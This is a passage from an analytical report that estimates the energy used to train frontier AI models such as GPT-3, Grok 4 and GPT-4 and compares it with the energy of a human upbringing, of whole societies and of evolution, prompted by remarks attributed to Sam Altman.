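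Training the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, took 30.8 million GPU-hours. At 700 W per GPU, that is 21.6 GWh, or about 6,200 reference humans. If each GPU-hour used as much energy as in Olmo 3's pretraining, including overheads, the total would be about 42 GWh, or 12,000 reference humans.

| Model | Energy of final training | What the figure covers | Reference humans |
|---|---|---|---|
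| GPT-3 (2020) | 1,287 MWh | Measured server power and PUE | 370 |
| BLOOM (2022) | 433 MWh | Chips at rated power | 120 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 21,600 MWh | Chips at rated power | 6,200 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think (2025) | 1,613 MWh | Measured chip power, estimated overheads | 460 |

### Disclosure under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their energy consumption. A developer that doesn't know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources it used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Under the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request the information but must keep it confidential.

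Even regulators may not get energy figures. *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the EU Ombudsman about the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act. He argued that the code's exemption for missing energy data contradicts the law and makes the disclosure duty unenforceable.

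The Commission is still working out how developers should measure energy. In April 2026 it asked them to contribute to a study that could lead to an energy label for AI, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the study covers development as well as training and use. A future standard could therefore require the kind of accounting that the Allen Institute did voluntarily.

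Public figures for training energy are still scarce. In *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026) list them for only three models: GPT-3, BLOOM and T5, a 2019 Google model that took 86 MWh to train. They note that developers of several recent frontier models have published neither the energy nor the full computation used in training, so outsiders must estimate both.

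## Grok 4: a frontier run estimated from outside

xAI has not published an energy figure for Grok 4, so the 310 GWh in this comparison is an outside estimate. Epoch AI used the same method as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3, multiplying chip-hours by power and then by overheads. But the institute could read the chip-hours and the chips' power from its own logs, and Epoch had to infer both:

**energy = H100-hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75**

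Epoch starts from 246 million H100-hours, where one H100-hour is one H100 chip running for an hour. At the chip's maximum power of 700 W, that is 172 GWh. Other data-centre hardware, such as network switches, raises the total to 350 GWh (a factor of 2.03), and cooling and electrical losses raise it to 420 GWh (a PUE of 1.2). Training runs typically average about three-quarters of peak power, which reduces the total to 315 GWh. Epoch gives 310 GWh, presumably because its published inputs are rounded.

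The estimated 310 GWh is about 89,000 times the reference human's 3.5 MWh. The chips alone, arguably the closer match for a brain without its body, used about 129 GWh, or 37,000 times the human figure.

### Power per chip

The power used by each chip is the best-supported part of the estimate. The 700 W figure is the maximum for one version of the H100, which Epoch assumes xAI installed in Colossus, its data centre in Memphis. The overheads are consistent with *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch. It finds that other server equipment brings the total to roughly twice the chips' rated power, and that cooling and other losses add 10 to 30%.

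Epoch's factors imply 1.7 kW per chip at peak. EPRI's figure for Colossus is lower, at about 150 MW of peak capacity when it held 100,000 H100s, or 1.5 kW per chip. Using 1.5 kW would cut the total to about 280 GWh.

Grok 4's total could also be higher. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for giants such as Google and Amazon but 1.4 for other companies, unless there is better evidence about a site. A PUE of 1.4 would raise Grok 4's total to about 370 GWh. Neither adjustment changes the ratio by more than about a fifth. Epoch's average of 1.28 kWh per chip-hour is also close to the 1.36 kWh for Olmo 3's pretraining, which used the same kind of chip.

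### Chip-hours

The figure of 246 million H100-hours is the weakest input. Epoch started from what it knew about the training of Grok 3, the previous model, and used xAI's vague public statements to judge how far the company had scaled up.

xAI's announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), describes reinforcement learning on a cluster of 200,000 chips "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times the computation "used previously". It doesn't give the length of the run or the number of chips in use at any given time. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, takes the tenfold increase to apply to reinforcement learning alone, compared with Grok 3. R&D World quotes a much bigger claim that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, made at the launch, "100 times more training than Grok 2".

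Musk's claim can't be right if it refers to total computation. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2 took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so 100 times as much would be 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit number format that most developers use for training, and EPRI reports that training runs typically achieve 30 to 40% of the peak. At 35%, 200,000 H100s would need more than 16 months to do that much computation, but Grok 4 came out less than five months after Grok 3.

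The statements are consistent if the last tenfold increase covers only reinforcement learning. Suppose Grok 3's reinforcement learning used about a tenth as much compute as its pretraining. Increasing it tenfold would then make the two about equal, and total compute would less than double.

Epoch AI's estimates of the run's operations and chip-hours are hard to reconcile. It puts the whole run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To do that in 246 million H100-hours, the chips would have to average 58% of their 16-bit peak, which is well above the typical range and nearly twice what Olmo 3's pretraining achieved. xAI may have done much of the work with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but can double a chip's speed. If it didn't, either the estimate of operations is too high or the estimate of chip-hours is too low. If the operations are right and the chips ran at 35% of their 16-bit peak, the run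 took about 405 million H100-hours.

Grok 3's schedule also suggests that Grok 4 took more chip-hours than Epoch estimates. EPRI reports that xAI used at least 100,000 H100s and may have trained Grok 3 for around 120 days. That would be 288 million H100-hours, already more than Epoch's total for Grok 4. If Grok 4 used the same amount of pretraining and then as many chip-hours again for reinforcement learning, the total would be 576 million. This is probably too high, because EPRI infers the 120 days from when the cluster opened and when pretraining finished, and the chips may not all have been in use the whole time.

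| Assumption | H100-hours | Energy | Reference humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Epoch's figure (illustrative) | 123 million | 160 GWh | 45,000 |
| Epoch's estimate | 246 million | 310 GWh | 89,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% of 16-bit peak | 405 million | 520 GWh | 150,000 |
| Grok 3's 120 days, twice over | 576 million | 740 GWh | 210,000 |

So 310 GWh is more likely to be too low than too high. But even the highest figure in the table is only 2.4 times Epoch's, and a ratio of roughly 100,000 fits most of the rows.

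The International Energy Agency (IEA) has a matching figure. OGN, an energy trade magazine, reports that the largest of the 283 AI models in the agency's dataset drew up to 154 MW and used about 310 GWh. The two figures are so close that they probably come from the same estimate.

### Operations per joule

Grok 4's rate of 450 billion operations per joule is twice that of Olmo 3's pretraining. The unusually high chip speed that Epoch's figures imply also explains nearly all of this gap. If Grok 4 used 520 GWh instead, its rate would fall to about 270 billion operations per joule, much closer to Olmo 3's.

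A range of 270 to 450 billion FLOP per joule is therefore safer than a single number. The reference human's 3.5 MWh could power about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP of training at the lower rate and 5.7 × 10²¹ at the higher rate.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of a run like this. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million and assumes that power costs 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. At those prices, 310 GWh costs $25 to $62 million, or 5 to 13% of the total. xAI had much more to gain from finishing sooner or using fewer chips than from saving energy, although running chips closer to their peak speed helps with all three.

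### Adding the experiments

These figures cover only the final run. At the AI companies with usable accounts, final runs accounted for about 10% to 23% of spending on research and development computing, based on the estimates for OpenAI and MiniMax. No such figure exists for xAI. If its share fell in the same range and energy use was proportional to spending, Grok 4's total, including research and development, would be between 1.3 and 3.1 terawatt-hours (TWh; 1 TWh is 1,000 GWh), or 390,000 to 890,000 times the reference human's energy.

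xAI may have spent relatively little on experiments. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, thinks the company "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result" instead of investing in better algorithms. If he is right, the final run was a larger share of xAI's computing, and the total is nearer 1.3 TWh or even below it.

### GPT-4

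OpenAI hasn't published the energy used to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, and the usual estimates start from leaked data. According to Transformer, the research firm SemiAnalysis analysed the data, which suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, for 90 to 100 days. Farrow (2025) uses the same numbers in *Musings on LLMs* and adds that a server with eight A100s draws 6.5 kW.

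The chips would fill 3,125 servers, which together draw about 20 MW and use 49 GWh in 100 days. Tor Björn Minde of the Swedish research institute RISE gets 50 GWh this way, although he attributes the details to OpenAI, not to a leak. The calculation leaves out the data centre's cooling. Applying a PUE of 1.2, as in the Grok 4 estimate, would bring the total to 59 GWh.

But the servers probably didn't draw full power the whole time. The IEA's estimate, as OGN reports it, is lower, at 42.4 GWh. It assumes a combined rated power of 22 MW over 14 weeks. Running at full power for that long would use 52 GWh, so the agency seems to have assumed an average of about 82%. At 42 to 59 GWh, training GPT-4 would have taken as much energy as 12,000 to 17,000 reference humans.

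Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took about 24 times as many operations as training GPT-4. It used only five to seven times as much energy, mostly because xAI had newer chips and, if Epoch's figures are right, kept them unusually busy.

### Models released since

For other frontier models of 2025, the best available evidence is an estimate of the number of operations, and some models have no estimate. OpenAI described GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as a new order of magnitude in computation. EPRI takes this to mean about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but Epoch AI lists 6.4 × 10²⁵. Epoch estimates 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but labels the figure speculative. It gives no estimate for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

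The table uses Grok 4's rate of 450 billion operations per joule to convert the GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4 figures to energy. If that rate is too high, training these models used more energy than the table shows.

| Model | Training FLOP | Energy | Reference humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 42–59 GWh | 12,000–17,000 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 0.64–2 × 10²⁶ | 40–120 GWh | 11,000–35,000 |
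| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 GWh | 27,000 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 310 GWh | 89,000 |

A newer model doesn't always take more energy to train. OpenAI used less pretraining computation for GPT-5, released in summer 2025, than for GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch analysis reported by Transformer. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of 2025. OpenAI also needed chips for experiments and for answering users. Reinforcement learning offered similar gains for much less computation.

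No usable public estimate of training energy exists for the frontier models of late 2025 and 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* charts Epoch's data up to August 2026, and the highest power draw it shows is still just over 100 MW. Companies may well have done larger runs since Grok 4 that no one outside them could measure.

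The size of the largest data centres gives a rough upper limit on the energy a training run could use. Epoch AI estimates that the largest by power in November 2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, had about 1,037 MW of computing equipment. With Epoch's usual factors for cooling and average load, a training run that used the entire site for 100 days would use about 2.2 TWh, or 640,000 times the reference human's energy. Models already on sale must have used less than this at New Carlisle, because the site only recently grew so large. Epoch also cautions that data centres often run many jobs at once.

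### Growth in power and energy

Epoch AI found that training power has grown by a factor of 2.1 each year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.9 to 2.2. It fitted this trend to 45 models released since 2011, each among the ten largest by training computation when it came out.

Training computation grew about twice as fast, roughly quadrupling each year. Epoch attributes the difference to three changes over ten years: hardware became 12 times as efficient, less precise number formats gave a further factor of eight, and training runs became four times as long.

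Longer runs reduce power but not energy, so energy per run has grown faster than power. It nearly triples each year if computation grows fourfold and efficiency improves by 40%, the annual rates that EPRI uses to illustrate the trend. Training GPT-3 took 1,287 MWh in 2020, and training Grok 4 took about 240 times as much five years later, which also means energy nearly tripled each year on average. Over the same period, the ratio to the reference human rose from 370 to 89,000.

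### Forecasts for 2028 and 2030

In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch forecast that the largest training runs would draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. They started from a draw of about 100 MW in early 2025 and projected that it would grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 each year.

Most of that range is above the historical trend because they expected the length of runs to grow more slowly. Many runs already lasted about 100 days, and a run of more than about 15 months would be pointless, since a competitor could start later with better chips and methods and finish at the same time with a better model. If developers can't make runs much longer, they need more chips at once to keep increasing computation. EPRI concedes that developers might instead accept slower growth in computation, in which case the power forecast would be too high.

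The forecast implies that the largest run would draw roughly 420 to 700 MW by November 2026. It isn't public whether any developer has reached that level, but some data centres are large enough. Besides New Carlisle, Epoch AI lists xAI's Colossus 2 at about 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is growth of 2.3 times a year, within the forecast range. The five largest sites planned for completion by 2028 would have 1.5 to 2.3 GW each, so a run of 1 to 2 GW looks feasible for a company willing to devote most of a site to it.

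The forecast for 2030 is much harder to assess. Even its lower end, 4 GW, is well above the planned size of any data centre on Epoch's list, and Ostrovsky notes that the largest power plant in the United States has a capacity of about 7 GW. Developers that need more power could connect several data centres by fibre-optic cable, and Google has already trained Gemini models across several metropolitan areas. However, EPRI says the upper end of its range is less likely to be achievable and that it didn't model limits on power supply in detail.

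These forecasts are for peak power, so the energy used also depends on how long the runs last. EPRI calculates that if runs lengthen by 15% a year, they will take 200 days by 2030. At three-quarters of peak power, a 200-day run would use about 14 TWh if its peak were 4 GW and about 58 TWh if its peak were 16 GW. That is 4 million to 16 million times what the reference human's brain uses in 20 years.

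## Counting food, parents, schools and society

Altman's first claim was that the human total should include 20 years of food. The brain alone uses 3.5 MWh. Adding the rest of the body, then the food supply, school and carers, and finally a share of all the energy a society uses raises the total to about 1,600 MWh, still far below the figure for Grok 4.

### The body and its food

A whole body uses about 100 W, or 17.5 MWh over 20 years, five times as much as the brain. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy estimates in NOVA's *The Evolution of Motherhood* that a child needs about 13 million food calories, or 15 MWh, between birth and the age when it can feed itself. If Altman's claim covers only the food a person eats, training Grok 4 took about 18,000 times as much energy as a human upbringing, compared with 89,000 times when counting the brain alone.

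Producing food takes 13 units of mostly fossil energy for every unit of energy in the food, according to the University of Michigan Center for Sustainable Systems' *U.S. Food System Factsheet*. That would add 228 MWh over the 20 years. National statistics give a slightly lower figure. The US food system used 12.5% of the country's energy in 2012, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Food system drove decline in U.S. per capita energy use*. That share of an American's 81 MWh a year (explained below) is about 10 MWh, or 200 MWh over 20 years.

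Much of this energy is used outside farms. Home refrigerators account for 13% of the food system's energy and transport for about 14%. The factsheet also includes a narrower figure for food production, 25.2 megajoules of fossil fuel per person per day, or 51 MWh over 20 years. With the broader figure of 200 MWh, the body and its food supply together use about 220 MWh.

### Schools and carers

Schooling adds less than food does. If a school building uses 3 MWh a year per pupil, an illustrative figure, 13 years of school would take 39 MWh. For comparison, the commercial sector, which includes schools, shops, offices and hospitals, uses 13% of US energy according to EIA's *U.S. energy facts explained*, or about 10.5 MWh a year per American.

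Teachers' time adds very little, because each teacher has many pupils. With 16 pupils to a teacher and 1,200 hours of school a year, each pupil's share of a teacher's time is 975 hours over 13 years. A body and its food supply use about 1.3 kWh an hour, on the figures above, so teachers account for just over 1 MWh of the roughly 40 MWh that schooling uses in total.

Carers spend far more time with each child. Hrdy says no other mammal has depended on so many others for so long while growing up. Counting eight hours a day of one adult's care for all 20 years adds 73 MWh at the same hourly rate, which brings the running total to about 330 MWh. This estimate is generous, since older children need less care and siblings share it.

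### A full share of national energy

The widest version counts all the energy a society uses, including for roads, hospitals, factories and heating, and divides it equally among its people. Epoch AI uses a US total of 94 quadrillion British thermal units (Btu) a year and a population of 340 million. A Btu is about 0.29 watt-hours, so each American's share is 81 MWh a year, or 1.6 GWh over 20 years. Mitchell Williams (2026) puts the total for 2025 at 96 quadrillion Btu, which would make the share about 83 MWh.

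This figure replaces the smaller ones because national energy use already includes farms and schools. It doesn't include the carers' own shares. Adding a third of one carer's share would bring the total to about 2.2 GWh, but doing this for every child would count that energy twice, once for the carer and once for the child.

A national share is a poor measure of what learning requires. Transport accounts for 38% of US energy use and industry for 35%, and most of that has little to do with any child's education. The share also depends on where the child lives. *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024) puts annual emissions at about 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide for a US resident and 1.9 tonnes for a resident of India. If energy use followed emissions, a child's share over 20 years in India would be about 0.2 GWh. American children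 don't learn eight times as much as Indian children, so most of the 1.6 GWh US share must reflect American wealth.

### Fuel and electricity

An American upbringing takes 1.6 GWh of primary energy, which includes the fuel burned in cars, furnaces and power stations. The AI figures count only electricity, so they exclude the heat lost by power stations that burn fuel, which is much of the fuel's energy. If this difference is ignored, an upbringing seems to take more energy than training GPT-3 (1.287 GWh) and about as much as training the 32B Olmo 3 Think model (1.613 GWh). Grok 4's training took 310 GWh, about 190 times as much as an upbringing.

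One way to put both sides in the same units is to convert the AI's electricity into the fuel burned to generate it. Epoch AI reports that gas turbines appear to have powered most of Grok 4's training. If they turned 40% of the gas's energy into electricity, the run used about 775 GWh of fuel, as much energy as 480 American upbringings. At the same efficiency, training GPT-3 used as much energy as two upbringings and training Olmo 3 used as much as two and a half, so after this conversion they are no longer on a par with one human.

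The other way is to count only electricity. Meridian's *US Per Capita Electricity Use Has Quietly Retreated to 2005 Levels* (2026) gives 12,835 kWh per American in 2024, or 257 MWh over 20 years. Training Grok 4 used 1,200 times as much. This comparison overstates the gap because it leaves out the petrol and gas that people burn directly.

The conversion matters once the human total includes diesel for tractors, because the AI total should then include the gas burned to power the data centre. It doesn't affect a comparison of the brain with the chips, since both figures measure the energy the learner itself uses.

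| What the human total includes | Energy over 20 years | Grok 4's electricity as a multiple | Grok 4's fuel as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 3.5 MWh | 89,000 | – |
| Whole body | 17.5 MWh | 18,000 | – |
| Body and food supply | 220 MWh | 1,400 | 3,500 |
| The same, plus schooling | 260 MWh | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| The same, plus carers | 330 MWh | 940 | 2,300 |
| Full share of US energy | 1,620 MWh | 190 | 480 |

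Altman is right that food matters, since counting it along with the energy used to produce it changes the ratio by more than a factor of ten. But no version of the human total comes within a factor of 100 of the energy used to train Grok 4.

### A whole body and a small model

Olin-Ammentorp counts the energy used by the body as well as the brain, because the whole body may help to gather the information that the brain learns from. He finds that 25 years of human life, about a generation, takes as much energy as training a model with 10 billion parameters. At 100 W, the body would use 22 MWh in that time. His human is five years older than the reference human used elsewhere in this report. He doesn't count the energy used to produce the person's food.

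The comparison depends on both the model's size and how much text it is trained on. At the efficiency of Olmo 3's pretraining, 22 MWh would train a 10-billion-parameter model on about 300 billion tokens. The smaller Olmo 3 base model has only 7 billion parameters, but it took 315 MWh, 14 times as much, because the Allen Institute trained it on trillions of tokens.

Olin-Ammentorp takes his result as evidence of an "extreme divide" in the brain's favour, even though the two energy totals are equal. A brain has 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, so it trains 10,000 to 100,000 times as many adjustable connections with the same energy. He acknowledges that this ratio may look inflated because it treats all learning as involving every synapse. He says the brain updates only the regions that an experience involves, whereas standard AI training adjusts all of a model's parameters. He sees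 this selectivity as one of the brain's main advantages.

If we count the body's energy because the body gathers information, we should also count the energy used to gather a model's data. For Olmo 3, adding the energy used to generate artificial training data would roughly double the total for the final runs.

### The same boundary for the machine

A model also depends on inputs other than the data centre's electricity, but making the chips is a relatively small one. Tomlinson and colleagues estimate that making one Nvidia A100 emits 150 kg of carbon dioxide, and they assume that a chip lasts 18 months. Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours, equal to the working lives of about 19,000 chips, so on these figures its share of the manufacturing emissions is 2,800 tonnes. That is 2% of the roughly 150,000 tonnes that Epoch AI estimates for the run's electricity. Including the servers that hold the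 chips, at 2,500 kg for every eight chips, would raise it to about 6%. Morrison and colleagues give a similar figure for Olmo 3, about 4%.

The data centre's buildings, which Tomlinson and colleagues don't count, would add more. But one training run's share is probably small, because a run takes months and a building can last for decades.

The energy attributed to staff depends almost entirely on how much of their lives is counted. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (2026) counts only their computers. The whole project to develop Noor, a large Arabic language model, used 59 MWh of electricity. Six researchers working full-time for six months, each with a laptop and a screen, used about 0.6 MWh, which the paper rounds up to 1 MWh. If each researcher were also assigned a full per-person share of US energy use for those six months, as the child is in the widest human total,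 they would add 243 MWh, about four times what the project used. Staff would add proportionally less at a larger developer. If 1,000 people worked on Grok 4 for a year (an illustrative number), their shares would total 81 GWh, about a quarter of the electricity used in training.

The largest item by far is the energy used by the people who wrote the training text. Pretraining the 32B Olmo 3 model used about 6 trillion tokens, or roughly 4.3 trillion words. Tomlinson and colleagues take 300 words an hour, Mark Twain's pace, as a typical writing speed. At that rate, the text represents 14 billion hours of work. The writers' brains alone would have used about 290 GWh in that time, 180 times the electricity used to train the model, and their whole bodies would have used 1.4 TWh. These figures are crude because the data include computer code and text that was not written at Twain's pace, but even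 a tenth of the total would far exceed the energy used in training.

Most people would reject this sum because the writers weren't working for the Allen Institute and would have used the energy anyway. But the same reasoning would exclude most of the child's food energy and share of national energy use. A student also learns from books that other people wrote. In *The Future of Being Human, Quietly Being Defined?*, Johar reads Altman as including the knowledge, institutions and tools from earlier generations, but language models draw on those too.

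### How much of an upbringing counts as learning

Children need food whether or not they learn anything, so a town that closed its school would save the heating and lighting but not the food. Cancelling Grok 4, by contrast, would have saved the 310 GWh. If we count only the energy that society could save by not teaching, the school accounts for about 40 MWh, most of it for the building. Some of that energy would be needed anyway, since the children would have to keep warm somewhere else.

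A child can't learn without staying alive, just as a chip can't train a model without cooling. This is a good reason to count the body's energy when estimating how much it takes to produce a capable adult from birth, but not when deciding whether to teach people who already exist. Neither question calls for counting a full share of national energy use, because people can learn just as well in societies that use far less.

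Besides skills, an upbringing also produces friendships, memories and a person who can enjoy life, and there is no neutral way to divide the energy among them. Dividing it by time gives very different answers depending on which hours count as learning. School takes up about 9% of the hours in 20 years, so its share of the American total would be about 140 MWh. Counting every waking hour would raise this to nearly 1,100 MWh. The division is even harder for rare skills, since a society trains many people for each top expert. It is less of a problem for a training run because all of the energy goes towards one product, the model.

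Researchers have already argued over this kind of division in a comparison of AI and human writing. Tomlinson and colleagues divided a US resident's annual emissions by the hours in a year, which gave about 1,700 grams an hour, or 1,400 grams for the time it takes to write a 250-word page. They estimated ChatGPT's emissions at about 2.2 grams per query, including a share of training. They left out the emissions of the writer's parents and, to be consistent, those of the engineers who built the AI.

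Stefan Pauliuk objected to this method in the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression*. (LCA, or life cycle assessment, is the standard method for adding up a product's environmental effects.) A person's annual emissions include holidays, home heating and public services, he wrote, and an hour of writing doesn't cause a proportional share of them. He would accept dividing food this way, but for buildings he would count only the office space the writer uses. He also expected AI to have much lower emissions per unit of text, so he was disputing the method more than the direction of the result. His objection also applies to counting a full share of national energy use as part of a child's learning.

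### Whether a life belongs in the sum

Some of Altman's critics object to the comparison itself. Atlantic staff writer Matteo Wong argued in *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026), republished by Kritik Bakış, that talk of "training" a human puts people and machines on equal terms. He wrote that a human life includes struggle, failure and aimless wandering, and that AI companies sell a way to skip all that. He noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar analogy a week earlier. Tom's Hardware reported that some commentators wondered whether Altman wants resources to go to machines instead of people.

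In *Sam Altman Fumes That It Takes Longer to Train a Human*, Landymore accepted that people in rich countries use a great deal of energy, but argued that this at least keeps them fed and warm, while much of what AI produces is unreliable or harmful. His claim about AI's output is easier to dispute than his point about food and heat, which people need whatever else they do.

Blair (2026) reported in *World Can't Believe CEO's 'Evil' Comment* that Altman's supporters said he was only making a technical point about energy. The full interview gives them some support. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Altman called concern about AI's electricity use "fair" and said the world needs to move quickly to nuclear, wind or solar power. Altman was also not the first to compare machines with human lives. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) listed a year of an average human life,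 at 11,023 pounds of carbon dioxide, in the same table as the training of several language models. The paper used it as a familiar comparison to show how much AI training emits.

We can measure the energy a person uses without judging what that person is worth. The moral objection applies to the further step of treating that energy as spent to get skilled work that a machine might do using less energy. Altman didn't state that step explicitly. Parents don't feed a child to get answers to questions, and they would be right to feed a child who never learned to answer any.

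Wong also argued that the comparison distracts from the main environmental concern, which is how much AI adds to climate change. The people who might have answered the same questions as a model still have to be raised, and they still eat, travel and heat their homes, so the energy used to train the model is added to theirs.

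## What evolution spent, and what it passed on in the genome

Even by the broadest count, a human upbringing takes less than a hundredth of the energy used to train Grok 4. Altman's point about evolution could reverse that result. Evolution adds between half a kilowatt-hour and hundreds of trillions of gigawatt-hours to the human total, depending on which ancestors are included and how many descendants their energy is divided among.

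### The 100 billion people

The 100 billion people Altman wanted to count go back to the first modern humans, as Quiroz-Gutierrez explains. If each of them had the reference human's brain, their brains used 350 million GWh (100 billion × 3.5 MWh). That is about 13 years of US energy use, and enough for 1.1 million training runs of Grok 4.

The headcount is reasonable. The demographic research group PRB estimates in *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* that about 117 billion people have been born, which would raise the total to 410 million GWh. Demographers have no data for more than 99% of human existence, so any such number rests on assumptions about early populations. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* says 117 billion is far too small.

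Assuming everyone lived 20 years is also a simplification, because many people died as infants and others lived well past 20, but these errors partly cancel. For illustration, if half of all people died in infancy and the other half lived to 40, the average per person would still be 3.5 MWh.

Evolution used as much energy as a million Grok 4 training runs, but that total does not settle the argument between Altman and his critics, because the energy led to more than one person. The comparison depends on how many people the energy is divided among.

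| Who shares the 350 million GWh | Energy added to one person | Grok 4's energy as a multiple of the new total |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 350 million GWh | Less than a millionth |
| The 8 billion people alive today | 44 MWh | 6,600 |
| All 100 billion people | 3.5 MWh | 44,000 |

Dividing the energy used over human history among everyone who ever lived adds one brain's worth to each person's total and halves the ratio of 89,000. Dividing it among only the people alive today adds about 13 brains' worth.

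Each row measures something different. The undivided total is the energy that human brains have used from the first modern humans to the present. One more child adds nothing to this total, because the ancestors used that energy whether or not the child is born. The shares in between are averages that will keep shrinking as more people are born.

A more basic problem with the 100 billion is that little of the evolution happened while these people were alive. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, writes in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, already had its basic organization when the first placental mammals appeared about 100 million years ago. Modern humans have existed for only a few hundred thousand years, and he sees no evidence that their brains use any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks. The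 100 billion people mostly added languages, tools and science, none of which is in the genome.

### A billion years of nervous systems

A proper count of evolution has to go back to the first animals with neurons. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, attempted one as part of a forecast of when "transformative" AI (TAI) might become affordable, meaning AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. She wanted to know how much computation developers would need if their methods were no better than natural selection. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, multiplied three numbers:

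**evolution's FLOP = seconds since the first neurons × animals alive at any time × FLOP per second for each animal**

Ajeya Cotra dated the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. She based the animal population on nematodes, tiny worms so numerous that about 10²¹ may be alive at once. One well-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumed each worm performs 10,000 FLOP per second. Together the worms perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second, which over 10¹⁶ seconds comes to the 10⁴¹ FLOP she called the evolution anchor.

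Large brains hardly affect the total. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the 7 billion people alive when she wrote together performed about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, nearly as much as all the worms. But humans were absent for almost the whole period, while she thinks the number of tiny animals has stayed fairly constant.

On these figures, training Grok 4 took as many operations as evolution performed in 50 seconds. The evolution anchor is enough for 200 trillion such runs. Cotra warns that she didn't investigate her inputs very thoroughly.

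Eight years earlier, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) made a similar calculation with insects in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects with 100,000 neurons each, as many as a fruit fly, and multiplied the total by ten to include all other animals, which makes 10²⁵ neurons. Depending on the level of detail, simulating one neuron takes anywhere from about 1 FLOP per second, for models that lump neurons together, to about 10 billion, for models that follow the electrical behaviour of each part of the cell.

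Over a billion years, those inputs give between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 4 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP is close to the low end, so the two calculations agree only if very simple models capture everything about a neuron that matters. Shulman and Bostrom state their range as the speed a computer would need to finish in one year, 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. Their lower figure is about a thousand times smaller than their inputs imply.

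### From operations to joules

Converting the evolution anchor to energy requires an estimate of how many operations a nervous system performs per joule. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 20 W, that is 50 trillion FLOP per joule, about 110 times the rate for training Grok 4. If worms are equally efficient, the anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP took 2 × 10²⁷ joules, or 560 trillion GWh, which is 1.8 trillion times the energy used to train Grok 4.

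Cotra's estimate can be checked against the energy that photosynthesis captures. Lloyd and Reilly (2025) estimate in *Natural Intelligence* that photosynthesis captures between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ W of the 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W of sunlight that reaches the Earth. The nervous systems in Cotra's estimate would have drawn an average of 2 × 10¹¹ W over 10¹⁶ seconds, or 0.02 to 0.2% of what photosynthesis captures. Such a small share seems possible, since plants, microbes and the rest of animals' bodies must use nearly all of the captured energy.

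The check also limits how inefficient the worms' nervous systems can have been. If they performed 1,000 times fewer operations per joule than a human brain, they would have needed between 20% and 200% of all the energy that photosynthesis captures, and the anchor would no longer be believable.

Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt review objections to Cotra's estimate in a draft titled *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. They tried to set a firmer limit by converting the Sun's energy into operations, first at the efficiency of a human brain and then at that of a whole human body. They got upper limits of 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, both slightly below Cotra's figure. These limits look too low. On Lloyd and Reilly's figures, photosynthesis has captured at least 10³⁰ joules since the first neurons, enough for 5 × 10⁴³ FLOP at 50 trillion FLOP per joule. Ahuja and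 Schmidt must have assumed much less energy or a much less efficient brain.

A still wider count would include all life, because cells, blood and muscles had to evolve before brains could. Lloyd and Reilly put the age of life at 4 billion years. At today's rate of photosynthesis, living things would have captured 10³¹ to 10³² joules in that time.

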